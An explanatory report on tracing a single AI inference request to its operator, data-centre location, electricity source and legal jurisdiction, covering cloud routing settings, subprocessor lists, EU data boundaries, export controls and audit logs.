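# Tracing AI inference to its operator, location, electricity source and legal jurisdiction

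## What it means to trace an AI computation

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce an answer. When someone asks an AI assistant a question, inference usually happens in a data centre, on chips owned by neither the user nor the company that brands the assistant. A request is a single call to the model, comprising the input sent and the output returned. Tracing a request means establishing, with evidence, who ran the computation, where the machines were, where their electricity came from and which states had legal power over the computation.

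"Traceability" is an older term in software engineering, where it covers links such as the one between a requirement and the code that meets it. Security engineers use it in a sense closer to the subject of this report. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) cites a design principle from NIST, the US standards agency, that people must be able to trace a security-relevant action to the entity on whose behalf it happens. *Outlining Traceability* (2021), a survey of the idea in AI principles and policy documents, describes a broader sense that includes how people built a system and for what purpose. Tracing a single inference concerns the machines that ran it, where they are, the electricity they used and the law that applies. It does not cover how or why people built the system, or explain why the model gave a particular answer.

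### The path of a request

Each later step returns to the following hypothetical case. An employee in Frankfurt asks an AI assistant to summarise a document. The employer buys the assistant from a software vendor that has no model of its own, so the vendor's application calls one on a cloud owned by a US company. The vendor can choose among three settings there. Global routing lets the cloud provider process the request in any region, meaning a named group of data centres in one area. EU-only routing limits the choice to regions in the European Union, and the third setting fixes a single region, such as Frankfurt. The employee can't tell from the screen which setting the vendor chose.

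The document first goes from the laptop to the vendor's application, which adds its own instructions and sends everything as a request. The request may pass through a reseller, a company that forwards requests to another company's model service. The model's developer may be yet another company. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, an account of faults in August and September 2025, describes three channels for its Claude models (its own programming interface, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI) and three families of chips that run them. Knowing that an answer came from Claude therefore doesn't identify the operator, the company that controlled the machines.

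*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a prompt arrives at the edge of Google's network and travels through the data-centre network to an AI computer. More than one model may work on the prompt. The paper's energy total for the Gemini assistant includes the energy used by supporting models that score, rank, classify and route prompts.

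The main model runs as many copies. *Vesta* (2026) describes the usual layout, in which a front-end scheduler sits in front of a collection of instances, each holding a replica of the model on accelerators, the chips that do the model's arithmetic. *Simulate Before You Scale* (Guhathakurta, Toslali and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. Admission control accepts or rejects the request. A router then picks an instance, which might be the least busy one or one that already holds intermediate results for the same opening text. The router uses periodic snapshots of how busy each instance is, which may be out of date by the time it acts. The chosen instance puts the request into a batch with other customers' requests. Each pass through the model processes the whole batch and produces one token, roughly a word fragment, for every request at the writing stage. New requests join the batch as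 others finish.

Reading the document and writing the summary are separate phases with different hardware demands, and some deployments run each phase on its own pool of machines. Work on the Frankfurt summary may therefore begin on one set of accelerators and end on another. Either set may be large, since Anthropic splits each of its models across tens of chips or more. Dozens of chips work on the summary for a few seconds while serving several unrelated users at once, which makes it hard to determine how much electricity one user consumed. The finished text then goes back through the vendor's application to the laptop.

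Under global routing, the choice of machine also determines the country where the computation runs. *SkyWalker* (2025) explains that this lets providers buy less hardware. A provider that serves each region only from local hardware must buy enough for every region's busiest hour. If overloaded regions can pass requests to regions with spare capacity, the provider needs only enough for the busiest hour of worldwide demand. Operators of ordinary websites have seldom done this, but the longer trip matters less for a language model, which often takes seconds or tens of seconds to answer. Global routing is now a standard product. *HACO* (2026) documents it at several providers, including Microsoft's Azure, whose global setting allows processing in any Azure region that has the model. If an employee sends the same document twice in one afternoon, the two summaries could be produced on different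 continents.

Requests also don't always go where the provider intends. On 5 August 2025, some requests to one Claude model began reaching servers configured for much longer inputs. The fault affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first and, after a routine load-balancing change, 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic deployed the fix on 4 September. The fault did not involve geography, but it shows that a routing rule doesn't prove where a request actually went.

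### Four questions that do not answer each other

Tracing an AI computation means identifying who ran it, where it ran, what electricity powered it and which law applied to it. Location is needed to identify the grid and the state on whose territory the machine stood, but location alone doesn't establish the operator, electricity source or jurisdiction.

If the employer learns that the operator is the US cloud company, the location is still unknown, because the company has regions on several continents. If the location turns out to be Frankfurt, the employer knows the local grid but not the electricity's source in the sense that companies report it. Location-based accounting assigns electricity the average emissions of the grid where the machines used it. Market-based accounting assigns it the emissions of the generation that the buyer has contracts or certificates for. For the same Google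 data centres in 2024, Elsworth and colleagues give 345 grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour by the first method and 94 by the second.

A single computation can fall under the laws of more than one country. The owner of a data centre in Frankfurt, for example, can be subject to American courts as well as German law. The European Data Protection Board, the joint body of Europe's data-protection authorities, accepts in *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024) that a company handling data inside the European Economic Area may still be subject to the law of a country outside it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) relays a distinction between three layers of sovereignty over computing: the territory where the machines are located, the nationality of the provider, and the nationality of the firm that made the chips. These can be three different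 countries. Conflicts between two countries' laws are a separate problem.

Practical control can be separate from all of these. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, distinguishes legal sovereignty, which is a matter of jurisdiction and ownership, from operational sovereignty, the ability to observe a system and act on it. *DICOMPUTE* (2026) notes that a locally housed system can still depend on someone abroad for a remote login service, software updates or custody of the encryption keys. Even running the model on the employee's own laptop would settle only where the computation happens, not which uses of the information are justified, as *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026) points out.

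### Five grades of evidence

People can know the same fact about a request in different ways, and a trace is of little use unless it states how each fact is known. Most cases fall into five grades.

1. Estimated. An outsider works the fact out from public figures and assumptions. Epoch AI, a research group, put a typical ChatGPT prompt at about 0.3 watt-hours in 2025 by assuming a model size and a type of chip.
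2. Promised by contract. The vendor's contract with the employer lists the companies that may handle the employee's document.
3. Recorded by the provider. CloudTrail, Amazon's log of activity in a customer's account, holds the region in which Bedrock processed a request.
4. Attested by hardware. A chip issues a signed statement of its own identity and of the software it is running, and the customer checks the signature.
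5. Independently checked. An auditor who does not rely on the provider's word goes to the data centre and inspects the machines.

Each fact about a request has its own grade. For the Frankfurt summary, the region might be a matter of record, the operator's identity a matter of contract, and the energy an estimate. An attestation is strong evidence of which chip ran which software but, taken alone, no evidence of the street address, so the grades don't form a simple ranking. Attestation is also mostly unavailable to customers at present. Working from vendor documentation of May 2026, Ansari found the technology in production at the infrastructure level, but none of the four large model services he examined (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Vertex AI and Amazon Bedrock) offered it through the interface that customers call.

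Estimates deserve particular suspicion because they look like measurements once copied into a table. Among the figures that Elsworth and colleagues collected, the EcoLogits calculator gave between 1.83 and 6.95 watt-hours for a short answer of 50 tokens, at least six times Epoch AI's figure for a typical prompt. The two figures describe different models and tasks, but a reader who sees only the numbers cannot tell.

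Ansari notes that a provider's regional logs show where it admitted and routed a request, but not which physical accelerator did the work. The logs are also reliable only if the provider is honest. His review rates how well twenty mechanisms for governing inference hold up against various adversaries, and finds none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself and wants to deceive.

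Other fields grade evidence in similar ways. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, from a review lasting a few weeks to continuous verification designed to catch active deception. *GreenPassport* (Lu, 2026), a scheme for the carbon accounting of single requests, labels every input as measured, disclosed, estimated or missing. The "missing" label is worth borrowing because people soon fill unmarked gaps with averages.

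### One request and a yearly total

Much of what providers publish about inference is an average or a total, even when it appears to describe one request. The best-known example is Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to Gemini in May 2025. Elsworth and colleagues summed the energy of the machines assigned to each model over a day or longer, including idle time, and scaled it up for cooling and other overheads. They divided each total by the model's number of prompts rather than metering prompts individually. They then ranked the models by energy per prompt, found the one that served the middle prompt of the day, and used that model's average as the median. To estimate emissions, they multiplied the energy figure by the previous year's average emissions factor for Google's data centres, which doesn't vary with the time of day or the local grid.

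That method works for describing a fleet, but it cannot be used to describe the Frankfurt request. Lu argues that regional yearly averages hide differences in model, chip, batch and hour, and can even rank two services in the wrong order. In one of his scenarios, a US customer's request causes emissions of 0.1220 grams of CO2 equivalent when a local service handles it, and 0.0148 grams at a hypothetical site in western China with clean electricity. The second figure is only as reliable as the evidence that the request went there and that the electricity was clean.

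*Synergies between AI Computing and Power Systems* (2025) explains why it is hard to get from the total to a single request. Work moves between data centres, and demand swings sharply over time. Proprietary schedulers hide the link between a computing task and the power it draws. Operators and their customers also have privacy and security reasons not to share detailed operating data.

### Who asks, and whether they need to know

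Regulators want to know whom to hold responsible and whom to order to stop. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies renting out computing power should keep records linking usage to real-world actors, so that authorities can attribute an incident afterwards, and should in some cases cut customers off. Banks and airlines already do comparable work for the state. The US executive order used as the paper's case study is no longer in force, and the proposal is aimed at large users of raw computing power. Services that sell access to a ready-made model, like the one in the Frankfurt case, fall outside the paper's definition of a compute provider. Inference also spreads responsibility more widely than training does. The model's developer, the company that serves it and the user who queries it are often three different parties, and an order to stop must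 reach the one that can carry it out. Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses, is a first step towards the necessary records, requiring providers of high-risk systems to build in automatic logging.

If the document contains personal data, the employer in Frankfurt has its own duties under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It is the controller, the party that decides why and how to process the data, and the vendor and the cloud company will normally be its processors. According to the EDPB, a controller should have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor ready at all times, however low the risk. How thoroughly it must check their safeguards depends on the risk. The employer can meet the first duty with a good list of companies, without tracing individual requests. But people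 also have a right to ask who received their data, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that they are in principle entitled to the recipients' actual identities. If the vendor switches between two clouds, the list may not be enough to answer such a request, because it doesn't show which cloud received that person's data.

A carbon accountant testing a claim that a computation ran on clean electricity needs to know at least where and when the electricity was used. *Information is Physical* (Şimşek) objects that the climate governance of AI rests largely on voluntary reporting, and relays the criticism that renewable energy certificates let companies overstate their reductions on paper.

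Traceability is a safety property in the same way that a number plate is a safety feature of a car. It does not make a model more truthful or less dangerous, but it helps people find those who can switch off a deployed model if it starts doing harm. It also supports accountability, which *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* says requires identifiable actors, a way to question them and the possibility of consequences, all backed by records.

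The opposing view, that aggregate reporting is enough for most purposes, has considerable merit. Google used a fleet-wide method to show a 33-fold fall in energy per median prompt within a year, without tracing any individual prompt. Heim and colleagues themselves hold that high-level, non-confidential data can be used to distinguish training from inference and measure how much computing a customer uses. More detailed records reduce privacy, and Ansari considers this loss greater for inference than for training because monitoring inference means observing what people ask. Privacy has conflicted with tracing in practice. Anthropic reports that its privacy controls made the faults of 2025 harder to find by limiting engineers' access to conversations.

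Aggregate data seems sufficient for energy trends and national statistics, and a per-request carbon figure built on estimates adds more apparent precision than knowledge. But aggregate data can't answer questions about a particular document or incident. For example, a yearly total can't show the employer whether this document left the European Union that afternoon. The privacy objection is weaker here than it first appears, because a record of operator, region and time would answer the question without including any of the document's text.

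## Identify who runs the computation, and for whom

Up to six parties can be involved in answering a user's request: the application vendor, a reseller, the model's developer, the cloud operator, the data centre's landlord and the owner of the chips. One company may fill several of these roles. The practical way to list them is to start with the company the customer pays and follow the contracts from there, because each contract tends to name the next party but rarely the one after it.

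Most of the evidence is contractual. The data-processing agreement between customer and vendor sets out what the vendor may do with the customer's personal data, and it usually refers to a list of subprocessors. In European data-protection law, a subprocessor is a company that a processor, such as the vendor, brings in to help handle that data.

| Party | Where its name appears | What is missing there |
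|---|---|---|
| Application vendor | Terms of service, data-processing agreement, invoice | Whether the vendor runs any model itself |
| Reseller | The vendor's subprocessor list | Which model service the reseller chose for a given request |
| Model developer | Product documentation, the model menu in the application | Who operates the machines |
| Cloud operator | Subprocessor lists, the cloud's terms for that particular model | Which of the listed companies handled a given request |
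| Data-centre landlord | Press releases, company filings | Whose requests ran in the building |
| Owner of the chips | Leases and loan agreements, seldom public | Any link to a customer |

The subprocessor list is the most useful of these documents, but it shows which companies are allowed to process data, not which ones have done so. Microsoft lists every AI subprocessor it has authorised to process customer or personal data, and customers can subscribe to notices of changes. Some subprocessors only help with troubleshooting or product development, so a company on the list may never have run a model for the customer. A single answer can also involve several companies. For example, Microsoft's Researcher agent can draft a report with one model and then use another to improve it.

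Invoices can also mislead, because the company that bills the customer may not be the one that runs the model. Microsoft sells access to Anthropic's Claude models through Foundry, its platform for software developers. According to an answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, Microsoft manages identity, billing and the programming interface, while Anthropic runs the models on infrastructure it manages itself.

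Landlords are even harder to identify. The Datatech Times' *TeraWulf lands Google credit backstop for $19bn Anthropic data campus* (2026) reports on a site in Kentucky that TeraWulf is developing and Anthropic has leased, with credit support from Google. Outsiders can learn of this arrangement because the companies announced it to investors. A customer's data-processing agreement doesn't need to mention it, since a landlord that supplies only a building and power doesn't handle anyone's data. The landlord is still worth identifying because it may hold the electricity contract.

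### Anthropic's models in Microsoft 365 Copilot

A list of the parties involved can quickly go out of date, as happened with Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Excel and Microsoft's other office programs. Its default models came from OpenAI and ran on machines that Microsoft operated. Administrators could at first opt in to Claude under Anthropic's own commercial terms. On 7 January 2026 Microsoft made Anthropic a subprocessor, which put the use of Claude under Microsoft's terms and data-protection addendum instead.

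This changed the contract but not which machines ran the model. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) warned that data still left Microsoft's cloud for Anthropic's data centres, mainly in the United States. Requests to Claude therefore fell outside the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to store and process customers' data within the EU and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA). Microsoft disclosed the exclusion in its documentation and left Claude off by default in the EU, EFTA and the UK.

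Even so, Claude could be on in Excel for European organisations, because Microsoft added a separate setting for Claude in its office programs in spring 2026. Microsoft turned this setting on by default for organisations in the EU, EFTA and the UK whose accounts were created after 25 March 2026, and told older customers to check their own default. itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*, a repost of Microsoft's notice, gives 4 May as the starting date. Processing under this setting also took place outside the boundary.

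Berry (2026) reports in *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot's Risk Profile* that OpenAI became a subprocessor for some Copilot services in June, so machines run by OpenAI could handle requests that had previously gone to Microsoft's. The models that OpenAI runs for Copilot fall within the EU Data Boundary. Berry found it unclear how the Copilot menu would distinguish them from the OpenAI models that Microsoft runs.

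Microsoft Copilot's arrangements for Claude are changing again this month. On 5 November, Microsoft announced in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* (Lamanna, 2026) that processing for customers in the EU and EFTA would move inside the boundary by the end of 2026. *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (Topedia Blog, 2026) gives December as the start of the move. On 9 December, Microsoft will also turn Claude on for all users in organisations that have never chosen a setting. It will do the same for organisations that had allowed Claude only in the office programs, unless they choose otherwise first, according to *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (erik365.blog, 2026).

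As of 5 December, Microsoft has promised the move but has not set a day for it. The 9 December date applies only to the new default, so a European administrator can't assume that every Claude request will stay in Europe from then on.

The promise doesn't cover two groups of requests. The first comes from the UK, which isn't part of the EU Data Boundary. Constantin (2026), in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December*, relays The Register's report that British organisations will get Claude by default while Anthropic processes their data in the United States. The second group is requests to some advanced models, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for which Anthropic must retain data, mostly for up to 30 days. These models stay off until an administrator enables them, and Microsoft's terms don't cover the data that Anthropic stores. itelio's *Anthropic Claude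 Fable 5 available in Copilot Cowork (Frontier)*, another reposted notice, describes Anthropic as an independent processor in this case. Whether Anthropic acts as Microsoft's subprocessor or as an independent processor can therefore depend on which Claude model the user picks for each request.

Anyone who wants to reconstruct a Copilot request later should save the date, the application, the model shown on screen, the organisation's settings and that day's version of the subprocessor list. A later version of the list is poor evidence of which subprocessors were in use at the time.

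### One model name, many services

The link between model and operator is weakest for open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so any company with enough hardware can sell access to the models.

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studies this market through AI Ping, a Chinese service that passes requests to many providers. It combines a sample of AI Ping's request logs from October to December 2025 with price lists, compatibility tests and continuous speed measurements. AI Ping listed 29 providers, of which 23 offered the model that the study labels DeepSeek-V3/R1 and 24 offered at least one DeepSeek model. Someone who knows only that a DeepSeek model produced a response therefore has 24 candidate operators from AI Ping's list.

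Services offering a model under the same name also behaved differently. Prices for popular models were mostly close to the developer's own, but speed and maximum input length varied widely. Some providers responded slowly to under 0.3% of more than a million calls, while others approached 5% on less traffic. When a request failed, a few returned an empty reply with the code that normally means success. Li and colleagues conclude that a customer buys a particular provider's version of a model at a particular time, with its own price, limits and reliability.

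Resellers have good reason to switch between these versions. With routing, about 1.5 million requests to Qwen3-32B cost 4,577 yuan, 37.8% less than the 7,355 yuan they would have cost at the official price. For DeepSeek-V3.2, routing raised average speed by about 90%. In the sample, 77.1% of default routing configurations selected for performance. When a reseller chooses by current speed, two requests sent a minute apart under the same model name can go to different companies.

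The study covers only one service's customers, its raw logs are private, and its threshold for a "slow" response is unpublished. Several authors belong to the team behind AI Ping, which has an interest in showing that routing is worthwhile, so I would be wary of the size of the savings. The number of companies offering the same model doesn't depend on those savings.

### What outside tests can establish

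A customer can test which model a service is running without the provider's help. In model equality testing, a method described by Li and colleagues, the tester sends a fixed set of prompts to the service many times, and sends the same prompts to a reference copy of the published weights. The tester then checks whether the two samples of answers are compatible with P = Q, where P is the distribution of the service's answers and Q is the distribution of the reference copy's.

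A clear difference shows that the service isn't delivering the reference model in the reference configuration, but not why. The provider may have stored the weights at lower precision to save memory, trained the model further, added a safety filter, rewritten the prompts or changed the default settings for choosing words. If the test finds no difference, any remaining difference was too small to detect with those prompts and that number of answers, and the provider could still change the model later. Closed models are harder to test because outsiders have no reference copy and can only compare one sales channel with another.

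Even a perfect test of this kind wouldn't identify the operator, because two companies that run the same weights with the same settings produce the same distribution of answers. Speed and error messages differ more between companies, so a sudden change in them may suggest a new operator, but an upgrade by the existing operator can cause the same change. Li and colleagues found that several models responded faster in the last week of measurement than in the first.

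### The parties to the Frankfurt request

For the Frankfurt summary, the employer can identify the application vendor from its contract, the model's developer from the vendor's documentation, and the US cloud company from the vendor's subprocessor list. The list includes no reseller, but that is good evidence that none was involved only if the agreement requires the vendor to list every company that handles the data.

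The employer should then read the cloud's terms for that particular model, in case the developer runs the machines, as Anthropic does in Foundry. If the terms confirm that the cloud company runs them, the operator's identity is a fact promised by contract. The vendor could make it a recorded fact by supplying the log entry for the request. The employer should mark the landlord and the owner of the chips as missing until a document identifies them, even though the cloud company is the natural guess for both.

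The cloud company has a similar problem identifying the end user. It knows its customer, the vendor. The vendor knows the employer, and the employer knows the employee, so no single party knows everyone involved.

### Know-your-customer rules for computing power

Know-your-customer rules require a company to establish who its clients are, as banks must. Several researchers want such rules for companies that provide computing power. Heim and colleagues also want these companies to secure their infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers do and cut customers off when necessary. Providers already have much of the necessary data, including billing details and basic technical measurements of how customers use the hardware. They can't establish finer details, such as what data a customer trained on, without access to the customer's code and data.

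Heim and colleagues used US Executive Order 14110 of 2023 as their case study. It would have required providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues proposed extending the checks to domestic customers whose use of computing power exceeded a high threshold. They also wanted the rules to cover AI companies that use their own data centres, so that a company couldn't avoid the checks by treating its work as internal.

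These proposals fit training better than inference, because a training customer is typically a large company that commits to a long job. Ansari points out that inference arrives as many small requests, many of them generated by software, and that a user can spread requests over many false accounts. Checking the account holder once is feasible, but establishing the person or purpose behind every request is a much larger task, which the law so far barely addresses. Ansari finds that the computing thresholds in the EU AI Act and in the revoked US order apply to training and don't mention inference.

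### The US rule of 19 November 2026

The customer's identity now matters under US export controls for some data centres anywhere in the world. For years these controls restricted shipments of advanced chips to China but mostly did not restrict remote use of the same chips. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, which concluded that its regulations did not cover providing computing power through the cloud. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips it could not import by using data centres in a third country. BIS (2026) says the new rule is meant to close this route.

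Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer covered chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China and Hong Kong. The licence applies to the chips, not to individual requests.

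"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rates about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. The total includes capacity across linked data centres, meaning sites that share resources and balance their workloads as a single system, so a provider can't stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's work between two of them.

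To comply, a provider must know where each customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. It must also know whether the customer is buying for somebody else, because the rule covers computing provided "to or for" the companies concerned, and it must add up the capacity those companies can use across linked sites. The rule also applies if the use changes after the chips arrive. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power before publication have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

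If a group based in Shenzhen bought the employer in the Frankfurt case, the employer would have a Chinese ultimate parent, although its staff, office and documents had not changed. Its summaries alone would fall far below the threshold. But the cloud company deals only with the vendor, so it might never learn of the purchase, and the same is true of every other company behind the vendor's account. Capacity is also hard to attribute when a customer's requests share batches with other customers' requests, though it is simple when the customer rents a thousand chips. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and the method of aggregation before the consultation closes on 19 January 2027.

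Location data can't fill the gap. Li and colleagues caution that a request's recorded origin may reflect the account's region, the point where the request entered the network or the provider's routing, rather than the user's location. Even a correct location wouldn't help, because this rule depends on corporate ownership.

### Privacy, cost and evasion

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) favour using computing power as a point of control but also describe the dangers. Monitoring can threaten personal privacy, leak commercially sensitive information, and concentrate power in whoever controls access. Their safeguards include exempting small-scale computing, developing verification methods that protect privacy, and reviewing the controls periodically.

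The reply on privacy is persuasive about identity, because a provider can check who owns a corporate customer without reading any prompts. It is weaker if a regulator also wants to know what the customer is doing, since billing and hardware data reveal little about what the computing is for.

On cost, Heim and colleagues answer that only customers with workloads worth tens to hundreds of millions of dollars would face the checks, and they expect little effect on competition. A high threshold spares most customers, but a customer who wants to avoid the checks will split its purchases, so the provider still has to find out which small accounts belong to the same large group. Resellers make this harder because the reseller, not the chip owner, knows the end customer. Requiring resellers to pass on the ownership details of large customers would address this more directly than monitoring requests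 more closely, though it would give the resellers' suppliers a valuable list of clients.

Customers can also move to another country, which is why Heim and colleagues consider international adoption essential. The US rule partly avoids this problem by applying to American-controlled chips wherever they are, but it doesn't cover chips outside US jurisdiction.

### When there is no clear operator

All of this assumes that a company is responsible for the machines and keeps records. In a computing marketplace, where hardware owners rent out their machines by the hour, each request has an operator, but the customer's contract may name only the marketplace. Tracing the operator then depends on whether the marketplace recorded which seller's machine handled the request and whether it had checked who the seller was.

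Volunteer computing may have no single operator. If members of a network each hold a few layers of a model, a request passes from one member's machine to the next, and no member computes the whole answer. The software's maintainers may not control any of the machines. An accurate entry for such a request would list every participant and the part each computed, but a network that lets people join anonymously can't provide that list.

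Open-weight models on private hardware present the opposite difficulty, because there is one operator but no outsider has a document that names it. Ansari treats this as a limit on his whole survey, because its ratings depend on evidence from commercial providers. He also relays the argument that capable open-weight models make control through a few large cloud companies partly obsolete. Rules for chip sellers can still affect a large private installation, but they do little about a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

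An operator that runs a model on its own hardware has the easiest chain to document. If the Frankfurt employer downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on its own server in its own building, it would be the vendor, operator, landlord and chip owner, and the developer would be the only outside party. The employer could identify all of these parties from its own files, but a regulator might not know that the computation had taken place.

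## Restrict and record where the request is processed

The employer in Frankfurt now knows which company runs the model, but not where. The location depends on a setting the vendor chose, and the best evidence of it is usually a log in the vendor's cloud account. To be able to answer the employer's question later, the vendor should choose a routing setting, forbid the others by policy, log where each request ran, and review the log.

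Data residency is a provider's commitment about where it stores data, and inference residency is its commitment about where it runs the model. OpenAI offers API customers storage in ten regions but commits to running the model locally only in the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. If a customer picks Japan or Australia, OpenAI stores data locally but may process the content elsewhere and hold it there temporarily. An October 2025 update to OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* extended storage to nine more countries, only two of which now also have local inference.

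### Choose a routing setting

The main services offer these choices in late 2026:

| Service | Where the model can run | If the customer specifies nothing | Effect on price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | Any region; an EU or US zone; one region | The customer must pick a type for each deployment, but "instant access" uses any region | 10% more for Claude in the US zone |
| Amazon Bedrock | All commercial regions; one geography, such as the EU; one region | The model identifier in the request decides | Global costs about 10% less than geographic |
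| Google Vertex AI | Anywhere; the EU or US; a named location | The address without a region is global | Global is cheapest |
| Anthropic's own interface | Anywhere; the US | Anywhere | 10% more for the US |
| OpenAI's own interface | Anywhere; the US, Europe or the UAE | Anywhere | 10% more for newer models |

On Azure, the customer chooses a type for each model deployment. Microsoft describes Global Standard as a common starting point, gives it the highest initial usage limits, and releases new models there first. Data-zone deployments process requests within the US or EU zone, and regional deployments process them in a single region, where fewer models may be available. All three types keep stored data in the geography the customer selected.

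Microsoft's EU zone extends beyond the European Union. As of May 2026 it included regions in Norway and Switzerland as well as France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Sweden, and Microsoft may add more without notice. OpenAI defines Europe as the European Economic Area plus Switzerland. Moberg's *In-Region Routing* reports that the reseller OpenRouter also includes the UK in its European routing. If the employer's contract promises processing "in the EU", someone should compare that phrase with the provider's list of countries.

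On Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud company, AWS, the vendor specifies in each request where it may be processed. If the request names only a model, it stays in the region that receives it. The vendor can instead name an inference profile, which is a list of regions Bedrock may choose from. According to AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles*, the list for a geographic profile never changes, and AWS creates a new profile with a new identifier when it wants to include another region. The global profile covers all commercial regions and grows as AWS adds more. With either kind of profile, Bedrock can send a request to a region that the vendor never enabled in its AWS account.

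A vendor can print the list of regions for any profile with a command given in AWS's *Unlocking AI flexibility in Switzerland*. For a customer in Zurich calling Claude Sonnet 4.5, the EU profile covers Stockholm, Paris, Milan, Spain, Ireland, Frankfurt and Zurich. The one-line description in the same output omits Zurich, so the vendor should rely on the list.

A request sent to Google's Frankfurt address may be processed outside Germany, depending on the model. Google Cloud's *Where your data lives and is processed* guarantees only that processing stays in the country or wider area to which the named location belongs. Some models run locally in Germany or France, while others may run anywhere in Google's EU area, so the vendor has to look up the commitment for its particular model. The global address carries no guarantee about where processing happens.

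Anthropic's *Data residency* describes a setting called `inference_geo`, which accepts only "global" and "us". A European vendor therefore can't use this interface to buy European inference and would have to get Claude through a cloud company that offers it. If the vendor chose "us", the employer would know that the model ran in the United States, but this wouldn't keep the processing in Europe.

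OpenAI sells inference in Europe. To use a region outside the US, a customer must get approval for special limits on abuse monitoring and sign a contract amendment. The customer can then restrict a whole project to Europe or send individual requests to a European address.

In the Frankfurt case, suppose the vendor uses Bedrock's EU profile. Using a single region instead would let the vendor state more precisely where requests are processed, but would give it less spare capacity when that region is busy.

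### Forbid the other settings

A routing choice written into one program doesn't restrict what other programmers write. Someone who copies sample code containing a global identifier can send documents worldwide without noticing, so the vendor needs a rule that blocks such requests.

To stop Bedrock from routing requests worldwide, the vendor has to deny the requested region value "unspecified" for global profiles, and AWS supplies a policy that does this across an entire organisation. AWS's *Global cross-Region inference* explains that Bedrock uses this value instead of the destination's name in the step that authorises worldwide routing. Many companies already block regions by name, but a rule that denies Oregon this way doesn't catch a global request that might run there.

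The vendor can't use a similar rule to remove a region from a geographic profile. If it blocks Paris but keeps using an EU profile that includes Paris, requests fail even though the other regions remain open. An employer that doesn't want requests processed in France needs a single-region setting or a profile that excludes France.

Azure has a policy that rejects deployments of a given type. Microsoft's example blocks Global Standard, so the vendor has to repeat the rule for the other types that can run anywhere: the global types for reserved capacity and batch jobs, and the developer type for testing customised models. Instant access, which is still in preview, requires no deployment, so the policy may not block it. I would test this before relying on the policy.

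Anthropic lets an administrator set a default geography and a list of allowed geographies for a workspace. Only the list restricts where requests can be processed, because a programmer can override the default in any request. A request for a geography outside the list returns an error.

With OpenAI, the safest arrangement is a project tied to the region. If the vendor uses a global project and selects Europe by changing the address, requests are not restricted to Europe when it forgets to make the change. The opposite mistake, using a regional address without approval, can be easy to notice. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Data Residency & Latency Effect* tried the American address, apparently without approval, and received an error message with instructions to use the general one.

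### Log the result and review the log

Bedrock provides the most informative record of the services compared here. CloudTrail, the AWS activity log, records ordinary model calls by default and keeps 90 days of history. A vendor that needs older entries must set up a "trail", which copies them to its own storage. The following entry for the Frankfurt summary is invented and shortened, but it uses AWS's format:

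```json
{
  "eventTime": "2026-12-04T13:07:42Z",
  "eventName": "Converse",
  "userIdentity": { "type": "IAMUser", "userName": "summary-app" },
  "sourceIPAddress": "192.0.2.14",
  "awsRegion": "eu-central-1",
  "requestParameters": { "modelId": "eu.example-model-v1" },
  "additionalEventData": { "inferenceRegion": "eu-west-3" },
  "requestID": "EXAMPLE-4417"
}
```

The request reached Bedrock on 4 December at 13:07 UTC, which was 14:07 in Frankfurt. The Frankfurt region (`eu-central-1`) received and recorded it, and the model ran in the Paris region (`eu-west-3`). The "eu" prefix in the model identifier shows that the vendor used the EU profile, so Paris was a permitted destination.

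The `awsRegion` field alone can't show whether the summary left Germany. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* warns that this field can differ from `inferenceRegion` when a request uses a profile covering several regions. The log stays in Frankfurt wherever the model runs, so its location doesn't show where the computation happened.

The log entry identifies the vendor's application, not the employee. The vendor can match the entry to the right document only if it saved the request number with its own record of who asked for the summary. The employer can't look up the entry alone because the log belongs to the vendor's account, so the employer's contract with the vendor should give it a right to the entry and specify how long the vendor must keep it.

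When an application streams an answer word by word, Bedrock logs a second event after the answer finishes. In AWS's current sample, this second event contains the inference region and the number of tokens read and written. The `parentRequestId` field links it to the original call. Counting both events as requests would double the apparent traffic.

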